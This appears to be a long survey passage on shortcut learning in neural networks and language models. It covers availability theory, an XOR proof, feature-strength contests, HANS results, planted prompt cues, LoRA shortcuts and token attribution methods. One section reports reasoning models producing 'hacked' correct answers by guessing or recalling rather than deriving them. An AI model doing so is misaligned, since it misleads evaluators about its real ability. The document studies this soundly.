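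Researchers generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut, and separately controlled how predictive and how available each feature was. The intended feature alone could give 90% accuracy. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so they measured how much more each network relied on it than the ideal classifier did.

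When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. When a shortcut's signal was 64 times as large as the other feature's, networks relied on the shortcut too much, even though it could give only 85% accuracy. Deeper networks did so more. A similar experiment used pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. An image classifier favored the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive.

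Linear models showed little of this bias, unlike the model in the two-weight example, because the data differed. Hermann and colleagues used imperfect features, so one combination of weights fitted best, and a linear model could find it whatever the sizes of the signals. In the two-weight example, both features are perfect and many combinations fit, so the size of the signal determines which one the model reaches.

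Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, relate availability to learning speed. In their analysis, each feature has an eigenvalue, a number that determines how fast the network learns it. If one feature's eigenvalue is twice another's, the network reduces its error on the first to 1% of its starting value in the time it takes to reduce its error on the second to 10%. Features that most training examples share get large eigenvalues. Lim, Kim and Moon also prove that a shortcut can dominate even when training penalizes overconfident outputs, the remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, so starvation is probably not the only cause.

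For a language model, availability depends largely on what it learned before the task. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measured how much information a probe needs to learn a feature from the activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Across the sentiment experiments, the probe needed between a fifth and nearly six times as much information to learn the spurious feature as to learn the intended one. After reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its outputs, models tended to use whichever feature was easier to extract. A concept can also be easy to extract, because language models tend to represent words for the same concept similarly.

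### A proof for a small network

Most of the theory above either treats networks as nearly linear or assumes that the features already exist inside them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves that training can settle on a shortcut in a network that has to learn its features from scratch.

Each example in this setting is a list of $d$ numbers, all $1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, so it is positive exactly when the first two numbers differ. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, which makes the rule harder to learn than one based on a single number. The third number, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random. The network has one hidden layer and trains on a fresh batch of examples at each step.

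An earlier proof had shown how many steps such a network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar showed that after about that many steps with a shortcut, the accuracies are almost certainly

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{match}} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{exception}} \le d^{-C}$$

for a large constant $C$. As $d$ grows, the network gets nearly every example right where the shortcut matches the label and nearly every exception wrong, although XOR would get them all right.

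The proof divides training into phases. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the useful sign. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut gets an early push that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of this growth phase, the network relies entirely on the shortcut for typical examples. In the last and longest phase, it is so confident on these examples that they contribute little to the gradient, and the XOR weights almost stop growing. This is much like the starvation in the two-weight model. The network is confidently wrong on the exceptions, so each one still contributes a large gradient, but there are too few of them to make the XOR weights grow much.

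In the last phase, the shortcut weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ changes at each step by roughly

$$\Delta w_{\text{sp}} \approx \eta\, w_{\text{sp}}\,\big(1 - \lambda - \sigma(\bar\gamma)\big)$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin that the shortcut produces. Growth stops when $\sigma(\bar\gamma) = 1-\lambda$. If 10% of examples are exceptions, the network stops at 90% confidence, or odds of nine to one. This is the same factor of nine by which a mention of food changed the odds in Matton and colleagues' formula.

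The theorem applies only if the share of exceptions, $\lambda$, shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, so it doesn't cover a fixed share such as 10%. In simulations with more exceptions, the shortcut weights first grew and then shrank. Some hidden units learned XOR later in training, while others kept the shortcut. In a simplified model of a single unit, the XOR weight grows at a rate of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. This rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning XOR takes much longer when exceptions are rare.

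Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, saw a similar order in an image classifier, which learned the color of digits before their shape. Random noise in the images increased the classifier's reliance on color, and smaller training batches reduced that reliance. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem assumes large batches, so the two results need not conflict. Some methods that reweight training data depend on this learning order, because they use a model's early mistakes to find the exceptions.

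### Measuring feature strength in a language model

In the XOR setting, the shortcut is simpler by design, but nobody can tell by inspection whether a text's language, tone or truthfulness is most available to a language model. A study published in August 2026 measured this by making pairs of features compete.

In one experiment, a classifier learns to separate Spanish code from English prose, so language and the presence of code each predict the category perfectly. The researcher then tests it on English code and Spanish prose, which were missing from training, to see which feature it relies on.

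| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, category X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, category Y |

The study found that the classifier put Spanish prose in category X and English code in category Y, which means it followed language.

The study covered 37 features. Some concerned form or style, such as formal wording or many numbers, and others concerned content, such as lying or harmful advice. A third kind were marks added by a program, such as the word "walnut", capital letters throughout, or "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with digits. The researcher could build 663 pairs from these features and ran each pair in both possible pairings, for a total of 1,326 contests. For language and code, one pairing is Spanish code against English prose, and the other is English code against Spanish prose. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the passages, and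 the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right features. Both categories drew on the same topics, so topic could not reveal which category a passage belonged to.

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. The researcher fine-tuned it on each contest and also trained probes on the original model's activations, averaged over all tokens in a passage.

The study measures the outcome of each contest in *nats*, the unit of log-odds in natural logarithms. Each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If a classifier puts Spanish prose in category X at odds of 20 to 1, that is 3 nats in favor of language. The outcome is averaged over the two test combinations.

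The researcher then gave each feature a number, its *strength*, chosen so that the difference between two features' strengths matched the result of their contest as closely as possible. Chess ratings predict games in a similar way. If language had a strength of 8 and code had 3, language should win by 5 nats. To test this, the researcher left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the rest and predicted which feature would win in the omitted pair. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

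The outcome depends mostly on how strong each feature is by itself, not on how a particular pair interacts. Almost all the exceptions occurred in fine-tuning. For example, the model relied on mood when it was fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but on confidence when it was fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones.

On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe rankings for four other models, including Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, were almost identical to the original, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The correlations for fine-tuning were lower, at 0.82 to 0.92. In an earlier version with 21 features, clearly separated pairs also had the same winner under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues,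 2026) links DPO to models that flatter users or give overlong answers.

A researcher designed the study's experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems ran most of the experiments. The researcher spot-checked passages and results but did not review the code in detail. They thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%. The passages were also synthetic, and the ranking partly broke down when six features competed at once instead of two. Real data usually contains many more than two predictive features, so the strengths are better evidence about which of two features a model prefers than about what it will learn from an ordinary dataset.

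### Why a probe follows the larger difference

For probes, simple arithmetic explains most of the ranking. Suppose a passage's average activation is a baseline $c$ plus one contribution for each feature. Spanish adds a vector $u$ and English subtracts it, while code adds a vector $v$ and prose subtracts it. The average is then $c+u+v$ for Spanish code and $c-u-v$ for English prose.

A simple probe draws a line between these two averages and scores each passage by how far along the line it lies from the midpoint $c$. The direction of the line is $u+v$. Spanish prose lies at $c+u-v$, so its score is

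$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v) = \|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2$$

The terms that mix $u$ and $v$ cancel, so the score is positive if $u$ is longer than $v$, and the probe then groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign. The probe therefore separates the texts by whichever feature changes the activations more. A feature's strength here is the squared length of its vector.

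For example, let $u = (3,1)$ and $v = (1,2)$. Their squared lengths are 10 and 5, so language should lead by 5. The probe's direction is $(4,3)$.

| Passage | Position relative to $c$ | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | (4, 3) | 16 + 9 = 25 | X |
| English prose | (−4, −3) | −16 − 9 = −25 | Y |
| Spanish prose | (2, −1) | 8 − 3 = 5 | X |
| English code | (−2, 1) | −8 + 3 = −5 | Y |

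The same squared relationship appeared in the two-weight model, where a signal three times as large had nine times the influence. The result is exact for a probe that assigns each passage to the class with the nearest average, and approximate for the probes in the study. It fitted the study's results well, even for unusual features such as leetspeak and capital letters.

The size of the activation difference was much worse at predicting which features a model relied on after fine-tuning, which changes the activations, than at predicting which features a probe relied on. Fine-tuned models relied on inserted marks much more than the activations would suggest, possibly because a word like "walnut" hardly affects an average over a whole passage, but a model can learn to detect it. The rankings for probes and fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.63, so a developer can't safely use one to predict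 the other.

### Lying is a weak feature

Leetspeak and language, which affect the whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. For probes, lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference ranked near the bottom in every layer.

A lie detector trained on lies that also happen to be emotional will probably learn to detect emotion. In one such experiment, the researcher tested the classifier on a calm passage claiming that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. Every sentence was false, but the classifier grouped the passage with the calm, truthful ones by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. Making the lies more blatant helped fine-tuning a little and probes hardly at all.

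The researcher repeated the tests of these features on Qwen3.6-27B, a model with about 16 times as many parameters. With fine-tuning, all the safety-related features became stronger. Harmful advice gained the most and became more competitive, but the others mostly remained weak, so a larger model reduces the problem without removing it.

### Helping the weaker feature

A developer who knows which feature should count can name it in the prompt. One prompt told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. When the researcher fine-tuned the small model with such prompts, it moved toward the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where it had favored the competing feature. On the larger model, this worked even when the named feature was lying.

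Naming the feature in the instruction did little to help probes, even when the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The activations for the passage barely changed. A developer who can't remove a correlation from the data may therefore get better results by fine-tuning a model with a clear instruction than by training a probe.

The other option is to add examples that break the correlation. To make a classifier detect code, the researcher could add Spanish prose to category Y of the training data and test on English code. Across all 663 pairs, adding a third combination usually moved the classifier 10 to 20 nats toward the intended feature. The classifier then got the fourth combination right in 69% of cases. The method consistently failed when the shortcut was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats, or odds of more than 300,000 to 1. Most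 failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

Training data that covers every combination of language and content except English code rules out language as the whole answer. But it still fits both "code belongs in X" and "only Spanish code belongs in X". The second rule gets English code wrong, and only training examples of English code can contradict it.

The study also added smaller numbers of exceptions from both missing combinations. Their effect depended on their number, not their share of the data. This result broadly agrees with Marty and colleagues' theory, in which each exception adds to the penalty for keeping the shortcut. The result also suggests that a developer with a very large dataset may not need to balance it, as long as it contains enough reviews from people who disliked the food.

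## Shortcuts in large language models

A classifier such as BERT learns a task from thousands of labeled examples, along with any spurious correlations in them. People usually give a large language model its task in a prompt, with a few examples or none. Prompting removes one source of shortcuts, but the model may have learned others in pretraining. It can also pick them up from the examples in the prompt or from later fine-tuning.

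### The word-overlap rule

The best-known structural shortcut in NLI is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This works for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". But the rule gives the same answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which means that the judge paid the actor.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) describe the overlap rule, which assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. They counted 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. A model could handle these 133 with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

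McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test whether models rely on word overlap. The dataset has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the word-overlap rule gives the right answer for half of them. HANS also covers two narrower rules. Under the *subsequence* rule, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the *constituent* rule, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

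BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it classified at least 95% of the sentence pairs correctly when the shortcut rules gave the right answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, its accuracy was 16% for word overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Earlier research suggested that BERT could tell the subject of a sentence from its object, yet it got almost none of the sentence pairs right when the subject and object were swapped. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed this failure more to the training data than to the model. When they added HANS-style examples to it, BERT got nearly all of HANS right. It could handle swapped subjects and objects even when the added examples included none. But when they left out passive sentences, BERT still got almost every misleading passive wrong.

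### Six shortcuts in prompted models

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested prompted models, mostly from 2023, on HANS pairs. Its test collection, Shortcut Suite, also contains 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI pairs and three versions of them altered in ways that should not affect the label. The negation version adds a statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. The position version adds a phrase like "and red is red" five times at the start or end of one sentence. The style version rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible.

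The table gives the accuracy of three models when the prompt contains no examples. For each HANS rule, it covers only pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 85.6% | 76.2% | 57.7% |
| Word overlap | 100.0% | 97.7% | 40.7% |
| Subsequence | 73.5% | 48.6% | 53.8% |
| Constituent | 80.0% | 47.2% | 34.9% |
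| Negation | 54.3% | 53.1% | 52.4% |
| Position | 67.4% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Style | 70.0% | 62.5% | 52.7% |

Simple word overlap no longer misled GPT-4, but the narrower rules still did. Its largest drop was on the negation test, where it also predicted contradiction more often, as a model relying on negation words would. But negation may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4 also lost 18 points on the position test, which adds no negation words, so strange text may lower its performance more generally.

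A model can also score low on HANS simply because it can't do the task. With examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3, a small open model, got every misleading pair wrong and every other HANS pair right, so it must have answered "entailment" every time. It probably couldn't do the task at all, since it scored only 36% on ordinary pairs, where guessing would give 33%.

### Cues planted in a prompt

A model can learn a shortcut in context from a handful of examples. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) put four labeled texts in a prompt and added a meaningless cue, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one of the labels. They then added the same cue to test texts with a different label. A model that had learned to rely on the cue instead of the text's meaning would label these test texts incorrectly.

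OPT-13B, an older open model, classified 96% of film review sentences correctly with an ordinary prompt, but only 62% when the cue pointed to the wrong label. The cue had much less effect when it appeared only in the prompt or only in the test texts, so the drop came mainly from the link between the cue and the label. In prompts with eight examples, putting the cue in one example lowered accuracy more than putting it in four.

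Accuracy also fell when the examples with one label imitated the style of Shakespeare or the Bible. A real prompt is unlikely to contain the sentence "This is a shortcut", but it could easily contain a less obvious cue of style, for instance if one reviewer wrote all the positive examples. Shared concepts can have the same effect, as with the cities and countries in Song and colleagues' prompts.

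### Grammar tied to a subject

In another structural shortcut, a model associates the grammar of a sentence with a subject area. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a model that answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but it has the same sequence of parts of speech as the first.

To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model, on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. The wording was neutral, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", so only the grammatical pattern indicated the kind of fact.

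The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% when they appeared in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. When the researchers replaced key words with their antonyms, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, so the pattern could outweigh the meaning of the sentence. With random words in the same pattern, it gave that answer only 13% of the time. Grammar alone therefore usually wasn't enough to produce the answer, and the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case.

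Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks such as sentiment classification. For each text, they recorded which instruction templates led the model to the right answer, then replaced words in all the templates with synonyms. GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with reworded versions of templates that had worked, and 36% with reworded versions of those that hadn't. They attribute such gaps to the models' reliance on grammar. The gap is weak evidence of this, because a template that failed once will probably fail again after a small change, whatever the reason. The researchers themselves call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since they couldn't confirm that these models had trained on the templates.

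They also report that this kind of reliance can make models less consistent in refusing harmful requests.

### Alcohol, smoking and drug use

Some shortcuts seem to come from associations in a model's general training. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked models to read the social history in a hospital patient's notes and label drug use as current, past, or none/unknown. A patient who drinks may be more likely to use drugs, but the model should report drug use only if the note records it.

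Given no examples, Llama 3.1 70B often made this mistake. Among notes that recorded no drug use, it wrongly reported drug use in 66% of those where the patient drank and 29% of the rest. The rate was 61% for notes where the patient smoked and 30% for the rest.

To test whether the model relied on the mentions of alcohol, Sakib and colleagues removed them and ran the model again. The rate of false reports in notes about drinkers fell from 66% to 55%. So the model relied on the mentions, but removing them closed only about 30% of the gap between the two groups of notes. Related content, such as smoking, could explain some of the remaining gap.

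The researchers could run this test because the dataset, unlike most, already marked where each note discussed alcohol and tobacco.

Llama also made more false reports for men than for women. Among notes about drinkers, the rates were 71% for men and 54% for women. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to reliance on gender, but didn't test the effect of changing only the patient's gender.

Medical training didn't solve the problem. With three examples in the prompt, a version of Llama 3 adapted for medicine wrongly reported drug use in 67% of the notes about drinkers, compared with 48% for the general model.

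### One token in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a large model a shortcut even if the cue is a single token. Mateos Salles (2026) studied this in a Brown University thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. A setting called the *rank* determines how many.

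In one experiment, Mateos Salles added a date at a random place in every training text of one class. After fine-tuning, he added a date to all 25,000 test texts, which belonged to two classes.

| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The date had always indicated the same class in training, and it almost completely determined the prediction. In other runs, models still used the added token when it appeared in only some texts of the class. The shortcut also formed when different texts had different dates, so it didn't depend on one exact date.

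Changing the rank didn't reliably reduce reliance on the shortcut. Mateos Salles measured this reliance as the gain in accuracy when test texts contained the helpful tokens. When added tokens made up about a tenth of each affected text, the gain for a small model on film reviews fell from 20 points at rank 1 to 7 at rank 64. With only one added token per text, a higher rank usually increased the model's reliance. His explanation, which resembles gradient starvation, is that the cue already leaves little error to reduce, so the extra weights go toward the shortcut. This pattern had exceptions, such as a larger model with added dates, for which the gain fell slightly as the rank rose.

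### Sentences without their nouns

Experiments with planted cues show that models can learn shortcuts, but they don't measure how much models use the cues already in familiar tests. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, examined this by corrupting NLI examples, for instance by removing the nouns. "A man is eating noodles" becomes "A is eating", and "The man is not eating" becomes "The is not eating". A reader can no longer tell who is eating what, but "not" still hints at a contradiction.

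They tested eight large language models, seven of which answered directly and one of which reasoned first. To compare models with different abilities, they calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each one kept:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{damaged}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. A model that scores 90% on intact pairs and 70% on damaged ones keeps 65% of its advantage over guessing. Damaged text also made some models repeat one answer. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could by adjusting the answers' scores.

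Without nouns in the input, the seven direct models kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. ANLI's writers had tried to fool strong models, so its examples contain fewer of the usual cues.

One possible explanation is that the models had memorized MultiNLI, which has been online for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for the premises. Open models did no better on damaged examples whose premises appeared in that data than on the others. ANLI's source texts also appeared there much more often than MultiNLI's.

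For a more direct test, they created 368 new examples from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for most of them, and volunteers checked the labels. Of these, 168 followed MultiNLI's instructions and style, while 148 avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 examples paired sentences from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles.

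| Seven direct models | MultiNLI style | Without the usual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage kept without nouns | 52–75% | 37–57% |
| Advantage kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every model kept more of its advantage on the MultiNLI-style examples when only the nouns were missing. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words like "not", the difference reversed for all seven models. Memorization can't explain this, because the examples were new. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as hypothesis length, but length alone wouldn't obviously cause the reversal.

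The results show that the models can use these cues when little else is left. But on intact examples without the usual cues, the seven models still scored 93% to 98%, at most 5 points below their scores on the MultiNLI-style examples. This suggests that current models can often make the right inference without these cues.

### Whether larger models rely on shortcuts less

Tang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both report that larger models rely on shortcuts more, but the evidence is mixed. On one set of film reviews, Tang and colleagues' misleading sentence lowered the smallest OPT model's accuracy by 22 points and the largest's by 34. On product reviews, it lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 50 points and the largest's by 35. They also found that the larger of two GPT-2 models lost far more accuracy than the smaller one. But the smaller model was barely better than guessing to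 begin with, so it may have learned neither the task nor the shortcut from the prompt.

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the effect of model size depended on the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 models on misleading constituent pairs.

| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 25.4% | 0.8% | 34.9% |
| Three examples | 33.1% | 12.1% | 1.6% |

When the prompt included examples, accuracy fell steadily as model size increased, but without examples the largest model did best. A larger model may be better at finding patterns in the examples, including ones that aren't part of the task, but three sizes of one model are too few to establish this.

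Later comparisons don't show reliance on shortcuts steadily rising or falling with model size. In Shaib and colleagues' controlled experiment, the 1B, 7B and 13B models' scores fell by 51, 41 and 54 points when the grammatical pattern was wrong. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3, which had the same training data. With nouns removed, the models kept 68% and 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI.

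Mateos Salles also found a large effect in a 24-billion-parameter model, which gained 12 points from the added tokens. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gained about 1 point in similar tests, but it may still have relied on them. A model that already gets 95% of ordinary texts right can gain at most 5 points from a helpful cue, however much it relies on that cue. A misleading cue is a better test for an accurate model.

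### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Asking a model to reason step by step lets it check a text's meaning before answering. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on misleading constituent pairs from 80% to 94%. But its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on misleading subsequence pairs, and from 85.6% to 81.3% on ordinary pairs.

A model's written reasoning can also follow the shortcut. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini Pro the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers". In its written analysis, the model treated the two sentences as equivalent and concluded that the first entailed the second.

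Asking for step-by-step reasoning was the most effective prompt in Sakib and colleagues' clinical tests. It reduced Llama's rate of false reports of drug use from 66% to 34% in notes about drinkers and from 29% to 7% in other notes. Alcohol still affected the model's answers. The gap shrank from 37 to 27 percentage points, but false reports went from 2.3 times to about five times as likely in notes about drinkers. The prompt also told the model to consider examples, which alone had reduced the rate in notes about drinkers to 48%, so reasoning may account for only part of the improvement.

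Newer models learn to reason during training, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested one of them, xAI's Grok 4.7. When they removed the nouns, it kept 43% of its advantage on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, a much smaller gap between the two than the other models showed. This could mean it depended less on MultiNLI's cues, but they tested it on only 400 examples per task and couldn't correct for repeated answers.

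On the new examples, Grok behaved more like the others. With nouns removed, it kept 50% of its advantage on the MultiNLI-style examples and 42% on those without the usual cues. Within the MultiNLI-style set, it lost 23 points less on examples that a simple classifier could label from the hypothesis alone. One reasoning model's unusual result on two old datasets is not enough to conclude that reasoning removes the problem.

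In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for a related failure in eleven models solving hard science and mathematics problems step by step. They counted a correct answer as "hacked" if the model had guessed, searched for or recalled it instead of deriving it as the problem required. This definition covers more than relying on a spurious feature, but in both cases the model gets right answers without showing the intended ability.

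A panel of language models judged the solutions. Among correct answers, the share judged to be hacked ranged from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44% for the older GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.5 at 21%. Newer versions usually hacked less often, but not always. Across all answers on a shared set of problems, Claude Opus's hacking rate fell from 50% in version 4.5 to 20% in version 4.7, then rose to 35% in version 4.8.

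These figures depend on what counts as a proper solution, which is disputable. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes from their product. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found a set with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack, but a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the multiplication proves the answer is correct. The panel also agreed with human experts only 75% of the time, although more of its errors were missed hacks than false alarms.

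A second experiment gives better evidence that some of the scores were inflated. Ren and colleagues told three of the models to avoid such methods and allowed them to decline a problem. With the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost correct answers were therefore ones the panel had considered hacked.

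Training a model to reason can also create new shortcuts. Such training often uses reinforcement learning, which may score only the final answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) produced a model that takes shortcuts by training it on mathematics problems whose answer always matched the question's index number.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that could choose between searching the web and running code. During training, some factual questions contained a tag that looked like a web index entry. The agent then searched more often when the tag appeared in mathematics problems, where searching was unnecessary. A measure of needless searches rose by 39.2 on one problem set and 19.9 on another.

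In the reverse experiment, adding code-related tags to mathematics problems in training barely increased the use of code on the main set of factual questions. During training, the agent had improved steadily at factual questions but had hardly improved at mathematics. This suggests that the shortcut formed where the agent was learning successfully, because rewards for correct searches also strengthened its response to the tag.

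## How word-level explanations are computed and tested

In most of the experiments above, researchers tested for a cue they already suspected. A word-level explanation doesn't require a suspected cue. It scores how much each token contributed to a single prediction. If "ramen" scores far above "delicious" in a positive review, the developer has a reason to look for a food shortcut. These scores are meant to describe the model, whereas word statistics like the odds ratio describe only the data.

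### Four ways to score a token

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and let $f(x)$ be the model's score for the label it predicted. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$ measures how quickly that score changes as the numbers in the embedding change. The simplest method takes the length of the gradient, or *gradient norm*:

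$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$$

A large value means that a tiny change to the token's embedding would change the score a lot. The value is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token counted for or against the label.

*Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient by the embedding:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

This can be positive or negative. In a linear model, it equals the exact amount that the token adds to the score.

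These two methods use the gradient only at the original text. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced *integrated gradients*, which averages gradients along a straight path from a *baseline* $x'$ to the text. The baseline is an input meant to contain no information, such as all-zero embeddings.

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

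In practice, a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the path. The token scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the text and on the baseline.

LIME doesn't need gradients, so it works on any model that returns an output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. A program makes thousands of copies of the text, deletes a random set of words from each, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words remain, by choosing the weights $w$ that minimize

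$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is a copy with words deleted, and $z'$ lists a 1 for each remaining word and a 0 for each deleted one. $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, so copies with few deletions count for more, and $\sigma$ controls how much more. Each word's weight is its score. To keep the explanation readable, LIME gives only a few words a nonzero weight.

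Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The highest-scoring words in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. These scores revealed a shortcut that was not visible from the accuracy alone, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those were about atheism.

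Researchers have since adapted these methods to large language models, where the prediction is usually the next token and each earlier token gets a score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) introduced new gradient-based scores. The researchers used six models and two datasets to test how well the scores identified tokens whose removal changed the prediction. Two of their methods did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations.

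### One sentence and three top words

Suppose a toy model scores the review "Quick, tasty ramen", and each word's embedding is a single number: 0.5 for "quick", 2 for "tasty" and 6 for "ramen". The model computes

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 + \min(x_3, 3) = 1.5 + 2 + 3 = 6.5$$

The last term is a shortcut that adds up to 3 points for mentioning food. Once it reaches 3 points, increasing $x_3$ has no further effect.

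| Method | "Quick" | "tasty" | "ramen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | **3** | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | **2** | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.5 | 2 | **3** |
| LIME | 1.5 | 2 | **3** |

The gradient norm ranks "quick" first because the model multiplies its embedding by 3. Gradient times input ranks "tasty" first because its larger embedding more than offsets its smaller weight. Both methods give "ramen" zero because its embedding is well above the ceiling, so a tiny change to it has no effect on the output. Deleting the word, however, would cut the score from 6.5 to 3.5.

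Integrated gradients detects the shortcut. As $x_3$ rises from 0 to 6, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in $x_3$, which is 6, gives an attribution of 3. LIME gives the same values because each word in this model adds a fixed amount, whichever other words remain. Sundararajan and colleagues used an example with a similar ceiling to argue against plain gradients.

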